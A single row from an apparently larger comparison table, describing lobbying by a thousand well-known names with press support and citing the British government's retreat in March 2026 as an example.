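| Lobbying | A thousand well-known names, with press support | A signature and some time | Rarely | Only once it becomes law | The British government's retreat, March 2026 |
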